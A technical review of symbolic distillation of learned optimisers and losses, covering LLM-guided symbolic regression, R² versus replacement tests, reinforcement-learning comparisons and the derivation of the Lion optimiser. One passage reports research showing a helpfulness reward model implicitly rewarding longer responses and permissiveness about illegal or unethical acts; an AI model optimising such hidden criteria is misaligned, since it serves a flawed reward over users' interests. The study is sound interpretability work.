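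PySR changes formulas at random. In a newer kind of symbolic regression, a language model proposes the structure, BFGS fits the constants as before, and the error on the data determines which candidates survive. A model trained on many physics and chemistry texts makes far better guesses than random mutation, but Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Evolution*, note that existing systems still typically need about 1,000 candidates per problem. They attribute this to the feedback, since a single error value doesn't show what is wrong with a formula.

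The system gives the language model more guidance. It tells the model whether to refine the current formula, change its structure, combine it with another or start afresh, favouring options that have led to improvements in similar situations. A diagnostic tool looks for patterns in the remaining errors (a regular wave suggests a missing periodic term), and the model periodically summarises which changes worked and which failed. On a benchmark of scientific equations, the system used 40% of the usual number of candidates, and its average error was 55% lower than that of earlier methods with one small language model and 37% lower with another.

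The saving matters less for learned optimisers, because checking a formula against recorded data already takes little compute. The language model's prior knowledge matters more, and it could help or mislead. Ma and colleagues tested three other language-model methods on their own physics problems, using neutral variable names. The best of the three ranked the options perfectly in about a fifth of cases on the problems with five options, and none succeeded on the continuous problems. The researchers warn that such methods may produce familiar formulas instead of the one that generated the data. With a learned optimiser, the model may return the familiar formula for Adam and leave out whatever is new.

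### Rewards as sums of criteria in words

Some learned objectives have inputs that no algebraic formula can use directly. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Its input is text, so there is no short list of numerical variables to choose from. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, approximate such a score with a weighted sum:

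$$r(x,y) \approx w_1 s_1(x,y) + w_2 s_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k s_k(x,y)$$

Each $s_n$ is a number from 0 to 1 that a second language model, the judge, assigns according to a criterion written in ordinary words.

The method adds one criterion at a time. It finds the prompts where the current sum is furthest from the true reward and shows another language model how responses to those prompts changed during training. That model suggests new criteria, and the method selects the one that reduces the error most. It keeps this criterion only if several judges score it similarly and the scores follow a smooth trend during training.

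For a reward model intended to promote helpfulness, one run produced three criteria: specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27) and more permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). A response that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on them has a weighted sum of 0.315 + 0.216 + 0.008 = 0.539. Developers would want to know about the third criterion, but a single run may miss it. The method found an undesirable criterion in 59% of 34 runs. Language models trained on the discovered criteria achieved over 90% of the true reward achieved by models trained on the original reward model.

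This differs from an equation like the weighted-tanh rule because only the weights and the addition are algebra. Anyone can calculate every term of the weighted-tanh rule exactly, differentiate it and work out what happens for inputs of any size. Here, the value of "specific and clear" is whatever score the judge, which contains a neural network, gives. Another judge may give a different score, and nobody can prove anything about the sum for all possible responses.

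The words are also less clear than they look. Chen and colleagues showed people example responses that the method had selected to illustrate a criterion, then asked them which of four descriptions was the right one. Participants chose correctly 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

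## How much of the learned behaviour an equation captures

Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not a good one exists, so researchers have to check the result. R² measures how closely the equation's outputs match those of the original loss function or optimiser on a fixed list of inputs. The replacement test trains models with the equation and with the original, then compares how well the models perform. The two tests can give different results because an error on one input in a fixed list does not affect the next input, whereas an error in one training step changes the parameters and therefore the next gradient. Later steps can add to the error or correct it.

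### Equal R², unequal training

Suppose a learned optimiser is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, and the noisy gradients have a typical size of 0.1. Its steps then have a standard deviation of 0.001. One surrogate equation gets every step wrong by δ = 0.000316, upwards or downwards at random. Another is wrong by the same amount but always in the same direction. Both have a squared error of $10^{-7}$ on every step, and the variance of the steps is $10^{-6}$, so both have an R² of 0.9.

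When gradient descent trains a parameter $x$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, each update pulls $x$ towards zero by $0.01hx$. A constant error of $\delta$ per update pushes $x$ away from zero until the two balance, at a distance of $\delta/(0.01h)$. Random errors of the same size partly cancel, so their typical effect is only $\delta/\sqrt{1-(1-0.01h)^2}$.

| Curvature $h$ | Displacement from random errors | Displacement from the constant error |
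|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0022 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 3.2 |
| 0, after 10,000 updates | 0.032 | 3.2 |

The random errors hardly matter, since the noise in the gradients already moves $x$ about three times as far. The constant error is harmless where the loss is steep, but it moves parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The average error distinguishes the two surrogates (zero for one, 0.000316 for the other), but R² does not, because it squares the errors and so loses their sign.

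R² can also understate how good a surrogate is. If a surrogate differs from a learned loss only by a term that doesn't depend on the model's parameters, its outputs may be far from the original's, but its gradients are identical, and so is the training. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether a distilled objective ranks the available options correctly. By that measure, their method was robust to noise. When they added small errors to the training inputs, the formulas ranked the options perfectly on 92 of 99 problems, compared with 88 without them.

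Engineers who model physical systems have the same difficulty, because a formula for a system's rate of change can fit well at each moment and still produce a trajectory that drifts away from the real one. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) fit candidate formulas to the rates of change that a network predicts, then simulate each candidate and keep the one whose whole trajectory is closest to the data. One could choose an equation for a learned optimiser in the same way, but each candidate would need its own training run.

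### How the sampled inputs change the score

R² also depends on which inputs go into it. Take an optimiser that clips softly, with steps proportional to $\tanh(g)$, and a surrogate that leaves out the clipping and just uses $g$. If the gradients are spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$, the scores are:

| Largest gradient $a$ | R² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | −0.40 |

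The same equation can be nearly perfect or worse than predicting a constant, depending on the gradients it is tested on. R² can also rise because the outputs vary more, even if the equation's errors stay the same. An error of 0.1 on every row gives an R² of 0.75 if the standard deviation of the outputs is 0.2, and 0.99 if it is 1.

Tan and colleagues report scores that vary widely within one network, which predicts house prices in California. They fitted a separate formula around each of five points, and the R² values, weighted towards nearby inputs, were −0.18, −0.17, −0.07, 0.21 and 0.81. A single score for this network would be a poor guide to how well a formula fits near any particular house.

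### Scores for known and learned optimisers

Before distilling learned optimisers, Zheng and colleagues tested their symbolic regression on rules with known formulas. The inputs were the latest 20 gradients from training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Rule to recover | R² | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.0 | 49 |
| An invented rule with a square and an exponential | 0.98 | 256 |
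| Momentum, $\beta = 0.6$ | 0.97 | 90 |
| Average with linearly falling weights | 0.94 | 126 |
| Adam | 0.89 | 879 |

The momentum equation has coefficients of 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12 for the five latest gradients, compared with exact values of 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.130. It replaces the rest of the sum with $0.05\,\text{asinh}(g_{t-5} + g_{t-6})$. If the gradients were independent and normally distributed with equal variances, the equation would score about 0.998. The reported score of 0.97 may be lower because real gradients are occasionally very large, and asinh shrinks large values.

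In these tests, the search reached only 0.89 on Adam, which has an exact formula. The best learned optimiser scored 0.88, so some or all of its shortfall could come from the search rather than from behaviour too complicated for a formula. The comparison is imperfect because this optimiser receives Adam's averages as inputs, which should make it easier to distil than Adam from raw gradients.

The paper's appendix gives a second set of scores, which don't agree well with the first. Momentum with $\beta = 0.5$ scored 0.83 and 0.85 on two small problems, although it should be easier to recover than momentum with $\beta = 0.6$ because its memory is shorter. Adam, with decay factors of 0.9 for both averages, scored only 0.25 and 0.31. The recurrent optimiser of the 2016 design scored 0.46 and 0.54, and the best learned optimiser scored 0.94 on both problems. Zheng and colleagues cite these results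 as further evidence of a reliable fit, which is hard to accept for Adam. They don't explain why the two sets differ. One likely cause is the sampled inputs, because the gradients came from different training problems.

### Losses after replacement

For the replacement test, Zheng and colleagues meta-trained optimisers on a small digit-recognition network and used them to train a deeper one. They then used the distilled equations to train the deeper network. The figures after the ± signs show how much the final loss varied.

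| Learned optimiser | Loss with the network | Loss with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design, improved meta-training | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| Two Adam-like inputs | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
| Two Adam-like inputs, improved meta-training | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Two Adam-like inputs, smaller network | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Three inputs, smaller network (the best) | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

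Replacing the best optimiser with its equation raised the loss by about an eighth, compared with about three quarters for the optimiser in the first row. The difference is probably due to their inputs. The optimiser in the first row receives only raw gradients, so its equation has to rebuild the network's memory from a limited window of past gradients. That optimiser also has the longest memory of those measured, with an average gradient age of 27.4 steps. The best optimiser receives running averages of the gradient, which already contain most of the memory it needs. The paper gives no R² for the optimiser in the first row, but the scores of 0.46 and 0.54 are for the version without improved meta-training. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because the losses varied so much.

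Equations with similar R² can perform very differently in training. Zheng and colleagues used the distilled equations, before any re-tuning, to train ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For the 2016 design, the equation from the first small problem (R² of 0.46) reached 13.4% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the one from the second (R² of 0.54) reached 70.0%. The best optimiser's equations both had an R² of 0.94 and reached 91.3% and 93.8%. The original networks needed too much memory to train a model of that size, so these accuracies don't show how much performance was lost in distillation.

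### Replacing parts of a language model

The replacement test needs a point of comparison, as a study of language models shows. Tan and colleagues replaced some layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with equations. They compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then fitted eight formulas to map one to the other. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original model's perplexity was 10.8.

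Replacing one layer with equations raised perplexity by 0.44. Deleting the layer raised it by only 0.57, so the equations recovered about a fifth of what the layer contributed. Errors also built up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced the ten easiest layers one at a time, the separate increases added up to about 4.9 points, but replacing all ten together raised perplexity by 19.7.

In half of the 28 layers the equations did no more damage than the compression alone, and in most of the others they did only slightly more. But in one early layer the damage was 4.8 points with compression alone and 1,982 points with the equations added. The paper reports no R² for these layers, so it is unclear whether a score on outputs would have predicted this damage.

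### Goldie and colleagues' comparison

Goldie and colleagues carried out the broadest set of replacement tests, in reinforcement learning. They asked which method of producing a training rule works best, and compared these:

- Black-box learning, which meta-trains a neural network and uses it as it is.
- Distillation into another network, either of the same size or with layers half as wide.
- Symbolic distillation with PySR.
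- Proposals from a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini), which started from a hand-made rule, wrote new ones as code and received the score of each.

The study applied these methods to several kinds of rule. The simplest was a drift function of the probability ratio and the advantage. Another was an optimiser whose eight inputs are the parameter's value, its gradient and six running averages of the gradient. A larger optimiser, OPEN, has about 20 inputs, including the size and sign of the gradient and its averages, the time elapsed, the depth of the layer, a measure of how inactive a neuron is, and a random number that encourages exploration. The study also covered Learned Policy Gradient, the recurrent rule for updating policies, and a recurrent version of OPEN.

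The non-recurrent rules came from meta-training on either the Ant robot or four MinAtar games. Goldie and colleagues tested each on ten tasks, namely the four games, four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a simplified version of Minecraft. They trained 16 agents per task and divided the scores by the original network's average score, so an equation that matched the network would score about 1.

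All the distillation methods used the same kind of data, artificial inputs paired with the original network's outputs, so the student networks are a useful control. If a student network learns the rule from these data and a formula doesn't, the data can't be the problem.

| Rule | Inputs | Student networks | Equation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift function | 2 | about as good as the original | about as good as the original | worse on the meta-training tasks, best on new ones |
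| Simple optimiser | 8 | poor on Ant, where the original also failed | poor | best |
| OPEN | about 20 | same-size student sometimes slightly better | failed | failed |
| Learned Policy Gradient, recurrent | 19 per step | both better on average, but the same-size student's gain was within the uncertainty | not attempted | not attempted |
| OPEN, recurrent | 20 per step | poor | not attempted | better than the original on new tasks |

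### Success with two inputs

Symbolic distillation clearly succeeded only with the drift function. The equation trained agents about as well as the network did, and sometimes slightly better on new tasks. The student networks had similar gains, so the improvement probably comes from distillation in general rather than from having a formula.

Goldie and colleagues publish the equations with rounded constants, which lets us check whether they meet the conditions for a valid drift function. The one from Ant can be rewritten as

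$$f(r,A) = \frac{\tanh\big(\tanh^2(\log r)\big) + (0.99\log r)^2}{\max\big(\tanh(0.19|A|),\ \tfrac{1}{1.28}\max(0.5 - A,\ 1-r,\ 0.53)\big)}$$

The numerator is never negative, its value and slope are both zero at $r = 1$, and the denominator is always at least 0.41, so the equation meets the conditions for every input. According to the equation, training starts to reverse a change at $r \approx 1.13$ for an advantage of 1 and at $r \approx 0.79$ for an advantage of −1. The formula that Lu and colleagues derived by hand has no such reversal for good actions, but it came from a different meta-training run, so the networks themselves may have differed.

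The equation from MinAtar fails the same check. Close to $r = 1$, and for advantages below about 1.7, it is approximately $0.57(r-1)A$, so its slope at $r = 1$ is not zero and its value is negative whenever the policy moves in the wrong direction. Replacing the negative values with zero would still leave a slope on one side. The network had zero slope at $r = 1$ and no negative values, whatever its weights, and distillation removed that guarantee. The replacement test didn't reveal this. One reason may be that the extra slope mostly multiplies the objective's gradient near $r = 1$ by a constant, about 0.43, and Adam largely cancels constant factors.

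### Failures with 8 and 20 inputs

With the eight-input optimiser, symbolic distillation had little to work with on Ant, because the original network had failed to learn there. After meta-training on MinAtar, the equation produced undefined numbers when the researchers tried it on new tasks. With the published constants, it is very nearly

$$u = 0.00037\,\max\big(0,\ 4.07 + m_{0.5} + m_{0.9} + m_{0.99} + m_{0.999} + 0.54g\big)$$

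where each $m$ is a running average of the gradient with the decay factor in its subscript. At zero gradient this gives a step of 0.0015, and the step can shrink to zero but never change sign. A MinAtar run with the paper's settings has about 39,000 updates, enough to move a parameter with no gradient at all by nearly 60. This is the constant error from the earlier example in an extreme form. It would disappear if the surrounding code subtracted the average step over all parameters, and what remained would be a reasonable momentum rule.

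No such correction could rescue the equation for OPEN on Ant:

$$u = -0.00041 - 0.00014\,c\,z$$

Here $z$ is the random number, and $c$ lies between 0.76 and 1 and depends only on the size of one gradient average. The equation contains no information about which direction lowers the loss. It is one of the almost constant formulas that the search returned for about 20 inputs. The same-size student network learned the rule from artificial data, so the failure came from the search for a formula.

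The equation does include the noise, which suggests another part of the explanation. If random noise made up 90% of the variance in an optimiser's outputs, an equation with only the noise would have an R² of 0.9 but would not train a model. An equation with only the gradient would have an R² of 0.1 and might still train quite well, because noise averages out over thousands of updates and the gradient's direction does not. The paper reports no R² for any of its equations, so we don't know how large the noise was here.

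The language model also failed on OPEN. It couldn't make good use of the additional inputs, even with a description of each, and many of its programs didn't run. It did best of all on the eight-input optimiser, but its rules had the advantage of learning rates that the researchers had tuned for each task.

### Recurrent rules and a single seed

Goldie and colleagues did not attempt symbolic distillation for the recurrent rules, which would have needed at least 380 variables. Even student networks did badly when trained to imitate recurrent OPEN. They learned from sequences of 20 or 100 steps, while the optimiser runs for up to tens of thousands of steps.

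The researchers recommend language-model proposals over symbolic distillation in almost every case where there is a good hand-made rule to start from. They also rate the language model's code as easier to understand, because the distilled equations contain many unexplained constants. They found little evidence that formulas generalise better than networks.

The main limitation is that each rule came from only one meta-training run, which is common in this field because the runs take a lot of compute. The 16 agents per task show how much results vary when agents train with the same frozen rule, but not how much the rule itself would vary with another seed. This probably matters little for the drift function, where everything worked. But with only one failed original network and one failed equation as evidence, it is hard to know whether eight inputs are too many for PySR.

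### Papers without an output score

Lu and colleagues give no R² for their hand-derived formula. Other papers can't calculate one because they search for formulas directly, so there is no original network to compare against. Finkelstein and Brum judge their update rules by training error alone. Their rules beat the best tuned standard optimiser in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark and network, and reduced the squared error in those cases by 44% overall. Finkelstein and Brum leave repeated runs with different random seeds to future work, so some of these wins may be luck.

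In November 2026, Perin, Anselmi and Deny searched directly for rules that could replace backpropagation, in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*. Their method gives each layer its own loss, a weighted sum of simple products of quantities available in that layer. It adjusts the weights in these sums so that minimising the layer losses together lowers the loss of the whole network. They report large reductions in that overall loss on small networks and datasets. An equation found this way is itself the learned rule, so there is no separate rule that it has to match.

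### What the unexplained variance may be

When there is an original network and R² is below 1, the behaviour the equation misses could be any of several things, some of which matter far more than others.

A low score may reflect information missing from the equation's inputs. For momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ and independent gradients, the latest 20 gradients account for only $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%, of the variance in the steps, so even a perfect formula limited to those gradients would score 0.33. With $\beta = 0.9$ the limit is 0.985. Random noise added by the optimiser also limits the score if it is not among the recorded inputs.

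What an equation leaves out may also be flaws in the network. Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict a chaotic system from a single trajectory and then distilled it into equations. The network was more accurate on that trajectory, but the equations had a much lower error on 200 new ones. They conclude that the network had overfitted, so at least some of what the equations left out was error. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) provides broader evidence, from 20 datasets with 50 trials each. Networks trained with a penalty on abrupt changes in their output led to more accurate equations than ordinary networks, whose functions tend to be spiky. Using this penalty on a learned optimiser would carry a risk, because a sharp response to large gradients may be what keeps training stable.

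Finally, the equation may miss behaviour that is rare but important. Suppose an optimiser warms up during the first 100 of 10,000 updates, and the equation ignores this, with errors in those updates as large as the standard deviation of the steps. If the equation is perfect afterwards, R² is 0.99, but training with it may diverge during the first 100 updates. Clipping poses the same problem because it may affect only a few steps in a run.

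An experiment can show whether the behaviour an equation omits is harmless. Researchers can train models using the equation for most inputs and the original network for those where the two differ most. If this combination does better than the equation alone, the missing behaviour mattered. Lu and colleagues ran this kind of test by adding the spikes in their drift network to the formula, and saw no improvement.

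### What to report

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation worked, and that researchers should report the losses that matter for the intended use. For an equation that stands in for a training rule, a report along these lines would include:

- R² on inputs that the search did not use, with separate scores for early and late training and for small and large gradients.
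- The average error as well as the squared error, and whether errors persist from one step to the next.
- The score of the same procedure on a rule with a known formula and the same inputs.
- Replacement tests at full length, on the meta-training tasks and on others, with the same settings and seeds for the network and the equation, and with a trivial rule for comparison.
- Results from several meta-training runs and several searches.
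- A check, on the formula itself, of any property that the original was designed to have.
- The equation with all its constants at full precision, and the rule for choosing it from the list of candidates.

Much of this takes little work. Computing the average error takes one line of code once the data for R² exist, and checking the drift conditions takes a few minutes with pen and paper. Repeating the meta-training takes the longest in reinforcement learning, but not always elsewhere. In Zheng and colleagues' work, meta-training took three to ten minutes, while the symbolic regression took five hours.

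## Simplifying an evolved program: the Lion optimiser

A search over programs produces code, so there is no network to distil, but the code can still be hard to understand. In 2023 a search at Google produced an optimiser of 21 statements, eight of which had no effect. People had to work through the rest before they could see that the program reduced to a six-line rule, which they named Lion, from "evolved sign momentum". *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) includes both the raw program and the short rule, so we can check each step between them.

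### How the search worked

Every candidate is a function that runs once per training step. It receives the parameters $\theta$, the gradient $g$, the current value $s$ of the learning-rate schedule, and two stored variables, $m$ and $v$, which start at zero. It returns the amount to subtract from the parameters and new values for $m$ and $v$. AdamW also stores two variables, so no candidate could use more memory than AdamW.

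The body of the function is a list of assignment statements, each applying one function to variables or constants. Chen, Liang and colleagues provided 45 functions (the paper's appendix counts 43), including arithmetic, roots, trigonometric functions, norms and interpolation. They left out loops and conditions because early trials with them brought no improvement. A mutation could insert a random statement, delete a statement, or change one argument of a statement.

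The paper gives a rough formula for the size of this search space. With 45 functions, ten variables and two arguments per statement, there are about $7 \times 10^{43}$ programs of 12 statements, before counting different constants. Good programs are also rare. A random search through more than two million programs found none as good as AdamW.

The researchers therefore started from AdamW, with a population of 1,000 programs. Each cycle worked much as in PySR, but with two random programs competing instead of 12. The search scored each program by using it to train a small model, either a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet or a two-layer language model. This took up to 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's AI chip. A run used 100 TPUs for about 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Five runs from AdamW, and another round from the best program found, took about 3,000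 TPU days in total.

The researchers also ran a search that could change only AdamW's constants, with four times the compute of the full search. It still did considerably worse, so better constants alone can't explain the improvement.

### Duplicate programs and redundant statements

Most of the generated programs never trained a model. Before running a program, the system traced how its outputs depended on its inputs and turned the result into a hash, a short code shared by programs that do the same calculation. If the system had already scored a program with the same hash, it reused that score. By the end of a run, it was reusing scores for 89% of new programs, which left 20,000 to 30,000 to evaluate.

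The same tracing shows which statements have no effect on the output. Across five runs, about 70% of statements were redundant by the end. Chen, Liang and colleagues allowed this on purpose because a redundant statement may be one mutation away from a useful one, which is also why PySR doesn't simplify after every change. Deleting the redundant statements afterwards made programs about three times shorter on average.

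The deletion is automatic and exact, but the hash can't detect that two different formulas are algebraically equal, because it combines codes for the functions that a program applies. For instance, it gives $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ and $\text{sign}(m)$ different codes, so a person has to notice that they are the same.

### Meta-overfitting and larger tasks

The small models are a proxy for the large ones that people want to train, which can need over 10,000 times as much compute. A program can therefore keep improving on the search's tasks while getting worse on others. To see when this meta-overfitting began, Chen, Liang and colleagues tested programs from each stage of a run on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one run, performance on the larger task began to fall after 15% of the search. In another, it kept improving until 90%, and that run's best program was better than any from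 the first.

Of 50 repeated runs, half began to overfit early and a few lasted much longer. The runs that lasted longest tended to produce the programs that generalised best. The search score rises in both kinds of run, so it can't be used by itself to tell them apart.

The researchers therefore tested the promising programs on progressively larger tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the proxy moved on to one a hundred times the size, and so on. This saves compute because weak programs drop out before the largest tasks.

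The searches produced several different programs, some of which resembled existing hand-made optimisers such as AdaGrad and AdaBelief. When the proxy task had less training data, the search tended to find programs with better regularisation, including one whose weight decay depended on the dot product of the parameters and the gradient. The researchers chose the program behind Lion for its performance, low memory use and simplicity. Lion's short formula is therefore partly a result of their choice, and doesn't show that good evolved optimisers are generally this simple.

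### From 21 statements to six

The table below goes through the raw program in order. The letters $p$, $q$, $c$, $d$ and $u$ stand for temporary variables, and the program ends by subtracting $u$ from the parameters.

| | Statement in the raw program | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shrink $g$ so that its norm is at most $s$ | removed after a test |
| 2 | shrink $m$ in the same way | redundant, since line 7 overwrites $m$ |
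| 3 | $p \leftarrow \sqrt{0.627}$ | redundant |
| 4 | $q \leftarrow \text{sign}(v)$ | redundant |
| 5 | $q \leftarrow v - v$ | redundant |
| 6 | $g \leftarrow \arcsin(g)$ | removed after a test |
| 7 | $m \leftarrow 0.1g + 0.9v$ | kept |
| 8 | $c \leftarrow m^2$ | part of $\text{sign}(m)$ |
| 9 | $v \leftarrow -0.109g + 1.109m$ | rewritten as an ordinary running average |
| 10 | $p \leftarrow \tanh(p)$ | redundant |
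| 11 | $s \leftarrow 0.000217s$ | replaced by a learning rate that the user sets |
| 12 | $u \leftarrow ms$ | kept, but moved to the end |
| 13 | $c \leftarrow \sqrt{c}$ | part of $\text{sign}(m)$ |
| 14 | $u \leftarrow u/c$ | part of $\text{sign}(m)$ |
| 15 | $d \leftarrow 0.460s$ | weight decay, with a strength that the user sets |
| 16 | $c \leftarrow c^2$ | redundant |
| 17 | $d \leftarrow d\theta$ | weight decay |
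| 18 | $m \leftarrow \cosh(u)$ | removed, since the next step overwrites $m$ |
| 19 | $s \leftarrow \tan(1.457)$ | redundant |
| 20 | $u \leftarrow u + d$ | kept |
| 21 | $s \leftarrow \cos(p)$ | redundant |

Lines 3, 10 and 21 together calculate a new learning rate after the program has used the old one for the last time. Automatic deletion removes them and five other statements, leaving 13. The paper's cleaned version has 12 because it multiplies by the learning rate once at the end, instead of separately for the update and the weight decay.

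The automatic deletion does not remove line 18, although the line is just as useless. The program returns $m$ as one of its outputs, and the tracing covers only a single training step, so the line appears to matter. But line 7 of the next step overwrites $m$ before anything that affects the result uses it, so there is no need to store $m$. Lion's main practical advantage is therefore that it stores one number per parameter instead of AdamW's two. Chen, Liang and colleagues needed at least 16 chips to train one image model with AdamW, and only 8 with Lion.

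Lines 8, 13 and 14 divide $m$ by the square root of its own square:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}} = \frac{m}{|m|} = \text{sign}(m)$$

The sign function was available to the search, but the evolved program computes it in three statements. These are probably left over from AdamW, which divides by the square root of an average of squared gradients, so evolution only had to change what was under the root.

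What remains is Lion:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t$$

The stored variable, $v$ in the program, is now $m$. Each step moves every parameter up or down by exactly $\alpha$, apart from weight decay, which shrinks each parameter towards zero by a fraction $\alpha\lambda$.

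### Two interpolations and the default of 0.99

Lines 7 and 9 both mix the gradient with a stored average. Writing $a$ and $b$ for their constants, we can substitute one into the other:

$$v_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,g + b\big[(1-a)\,g + a v\big] = (1-ab)\,g + ab\,v$$

So the two lines together are a single running average with the decay factor $ab$. Because $b$ is greater than 1, line 9 pushes the average away from the new gradient and undoes most of what line 7 has just added. With the constants in the paper's cleaned program, $a = 0.899$ and $b = 1.109$, the result is

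$$v_{\text{new}} \approx 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$$

Lion's published default is $\beta_2 = 0.99$, which gives the new gradient more than three times that weight. The default seems to come from rounding, since the paper describes the constants as roughly 0.9 and 1.1, and their product is 0.99. The cleaned program's 0.899 is also shortened, from 0.89999998, and even that small change matters because the weight on the gradient is the small difference between 1 and $ab$.

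| Constants | Weight of the new gradient in the average | Steps until an old gradient's weight has halved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw program: 0.89999998 and 1.10913 | 0.0018 | 389 |
| Cleaned program: 0.899 and 1.109 | 0.0030 | 230 |
| Rounded: 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.0100 | 69 |

With Lion's default settings, the weight on old gradients thus decays more than five times as fast as in the evolved program. The change from 0.998 to 0.99 is not an algebraic simplification, and the paper reports no experiment that compares the two values. The change may be harmless or even helpful. For language models, Chen, Liang and colleagues lowered $\beta_2$ further, to 0.98, with $\beta_1 = 0.95$, and found that a smaller $\beta_2$ made training more stable.

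### Which steps are exact

Removing the redundant statements and line 18 leaves every parameter update unchanged, as does merging the interpolations if the constant stays at 0.9982. Replacing $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ with the sign is exact except at $m = 0$, where the division is undefined and the sign is zero. Chen, Liang and colleagues also point out that Lion doesn't need Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. The correction divides by a positive number, which doesn't change the sign.

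Lines 1 and 6 are different, because removing them can change the updates. Suppose that for some parameter the stored average is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.5. Without clipping, the mixture is $0.1 \times (-0.5) + 0.9 \times 0.02 = -0.032$. If the whole gradient is longer than the threshold allows and line 1 shrinks it to a fifth, the mixture becomes $-0.01 + 0.018 = +0.008$, and the parameter moves the other way. Clipping has this effect because the factor by which it shrinks the gradient varies from step to step. If the factor were constant, the average would shrink by the same amount and the updates would not change. The threshold also follows the learning-rate schedule.

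The arcsin matters much less. For a gradient of 0.1 it gives 0.1002, and most individual gradients in a large network are far smaller than that after clipping. The arcsin may also have depended on the clipping, as it is undefined for numbers above 1.

The researchers say they removed both because they observed no loss of quality without them. They publish no figures for this test, so we don't know which tasks they tried it on or how large a difference they could have detected. Lion's many later results show that the short rule works well, but not that it behaves like the raw program, and the paper reports no test that replaces one with the other.

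Lion could be simplified further by setting $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal. It would then need only one average and would become the older method of taking the sign of momentum. In the paper's results for a small image model, Lion reached 79.5% accuracy, AdamW 78.9%, and the single-average version 78.2% with a decay factor of either 0.9 or 0.99. The two averages let Lion retain old gradients for a long time and still respond quickly to the newest one, which has about 11 times the weight of the one before it.

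### Why weight decay limits every parameter

The search selected Lion for its results on particular tasks, so there was no guarantee that it would converge, and it was unclear what it would converge to. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion minimises the loss subject to the constraint that no parameter is larger than $1/\lambda$ in absolute value.

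The bound itself follows from rearranging the update:

$$\theta_t = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \alpha\lambda \left(-\frac{\text{sign}(c_t)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The term in brackets is always $+1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$. Each step therefore moves the parameter a small fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the way towards one end of the interval from $-1/\lambda$ to $1/\lambda$. A parameter inside the interval can't leave it. If a parameter starts outside, its distance from the interval shrinks by at least the factor $1 - \alpha\lambda$ per step. This holds for any gradients, however noisy.

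Chen, Liu and colleagues saw this in practice. When they trained an image network with $\lambda = 10$, all its parameters were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. The weight decay of 0.46 in the evolved program gives a much looser bound of about 2.2. Chen, Liang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, which gives a bound of 100 that very probably had no effect.

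### The Lyapunov argument

The remaining step is to show that Lion finds a minimum inside these limits. Tracking the loss alone is not enough, because momentum can make it rise for a while. The standard solution is to track a Lyapunov function, which combines the loss with the optimiser's state and never increases.

The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version of Lion with exact gradients, infinitely small steps and only one average. A dot means the rate of change:

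$$\dot m = \nabla f(\theta) - m, \qquad \dot\theta = -\big(\text{sign}(m) + \lambda\theta\big)$$

For parameters within the bound, the Lyapunov function is

$$H(\theta, m) = f(\theta) + \sum_i \big(|m_i| + \lambda m_i \theta_i\big)$$

No term in the sum can be negative, because $|\lambda\theta_i| \le 1$. So $H$ is never below the loss, and it equals the loss when $m = 0$. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

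$$\dot H = (\nabla f + \lambda m)\cdot\dot\theta + \big(\text{sign}(m) + \lambda\theta\big)\cdot\dot m$$

Substituting the two equations of motion makes the gradient cancel:

$$\dot H = -\big(\text{sign}(m)+\lambda\theta\big)\cdot\big(\nabla f + \lambda m - \nabla f + m\big) = -(1+\lambda)\sum_i \big(|m_i| + \lambda m_i\theta_i\big) \le 0$$

So $H$ keeps falling until every term in the sum is zero. For each parameter this means that either $m_i = 0$ or $\theta_i = -\text{sign}(m_i)/\lambda$. When the system has come to rest, $m$ equals the gradient. Each parameter then either has a gradient of zero or sits at its limit, with the loss still falling in the direction that the limit blocks. Those are the conditions for a minimum under the constraint. (As usual with neural networks, they don't rule out a local minimum or a saddle point.)

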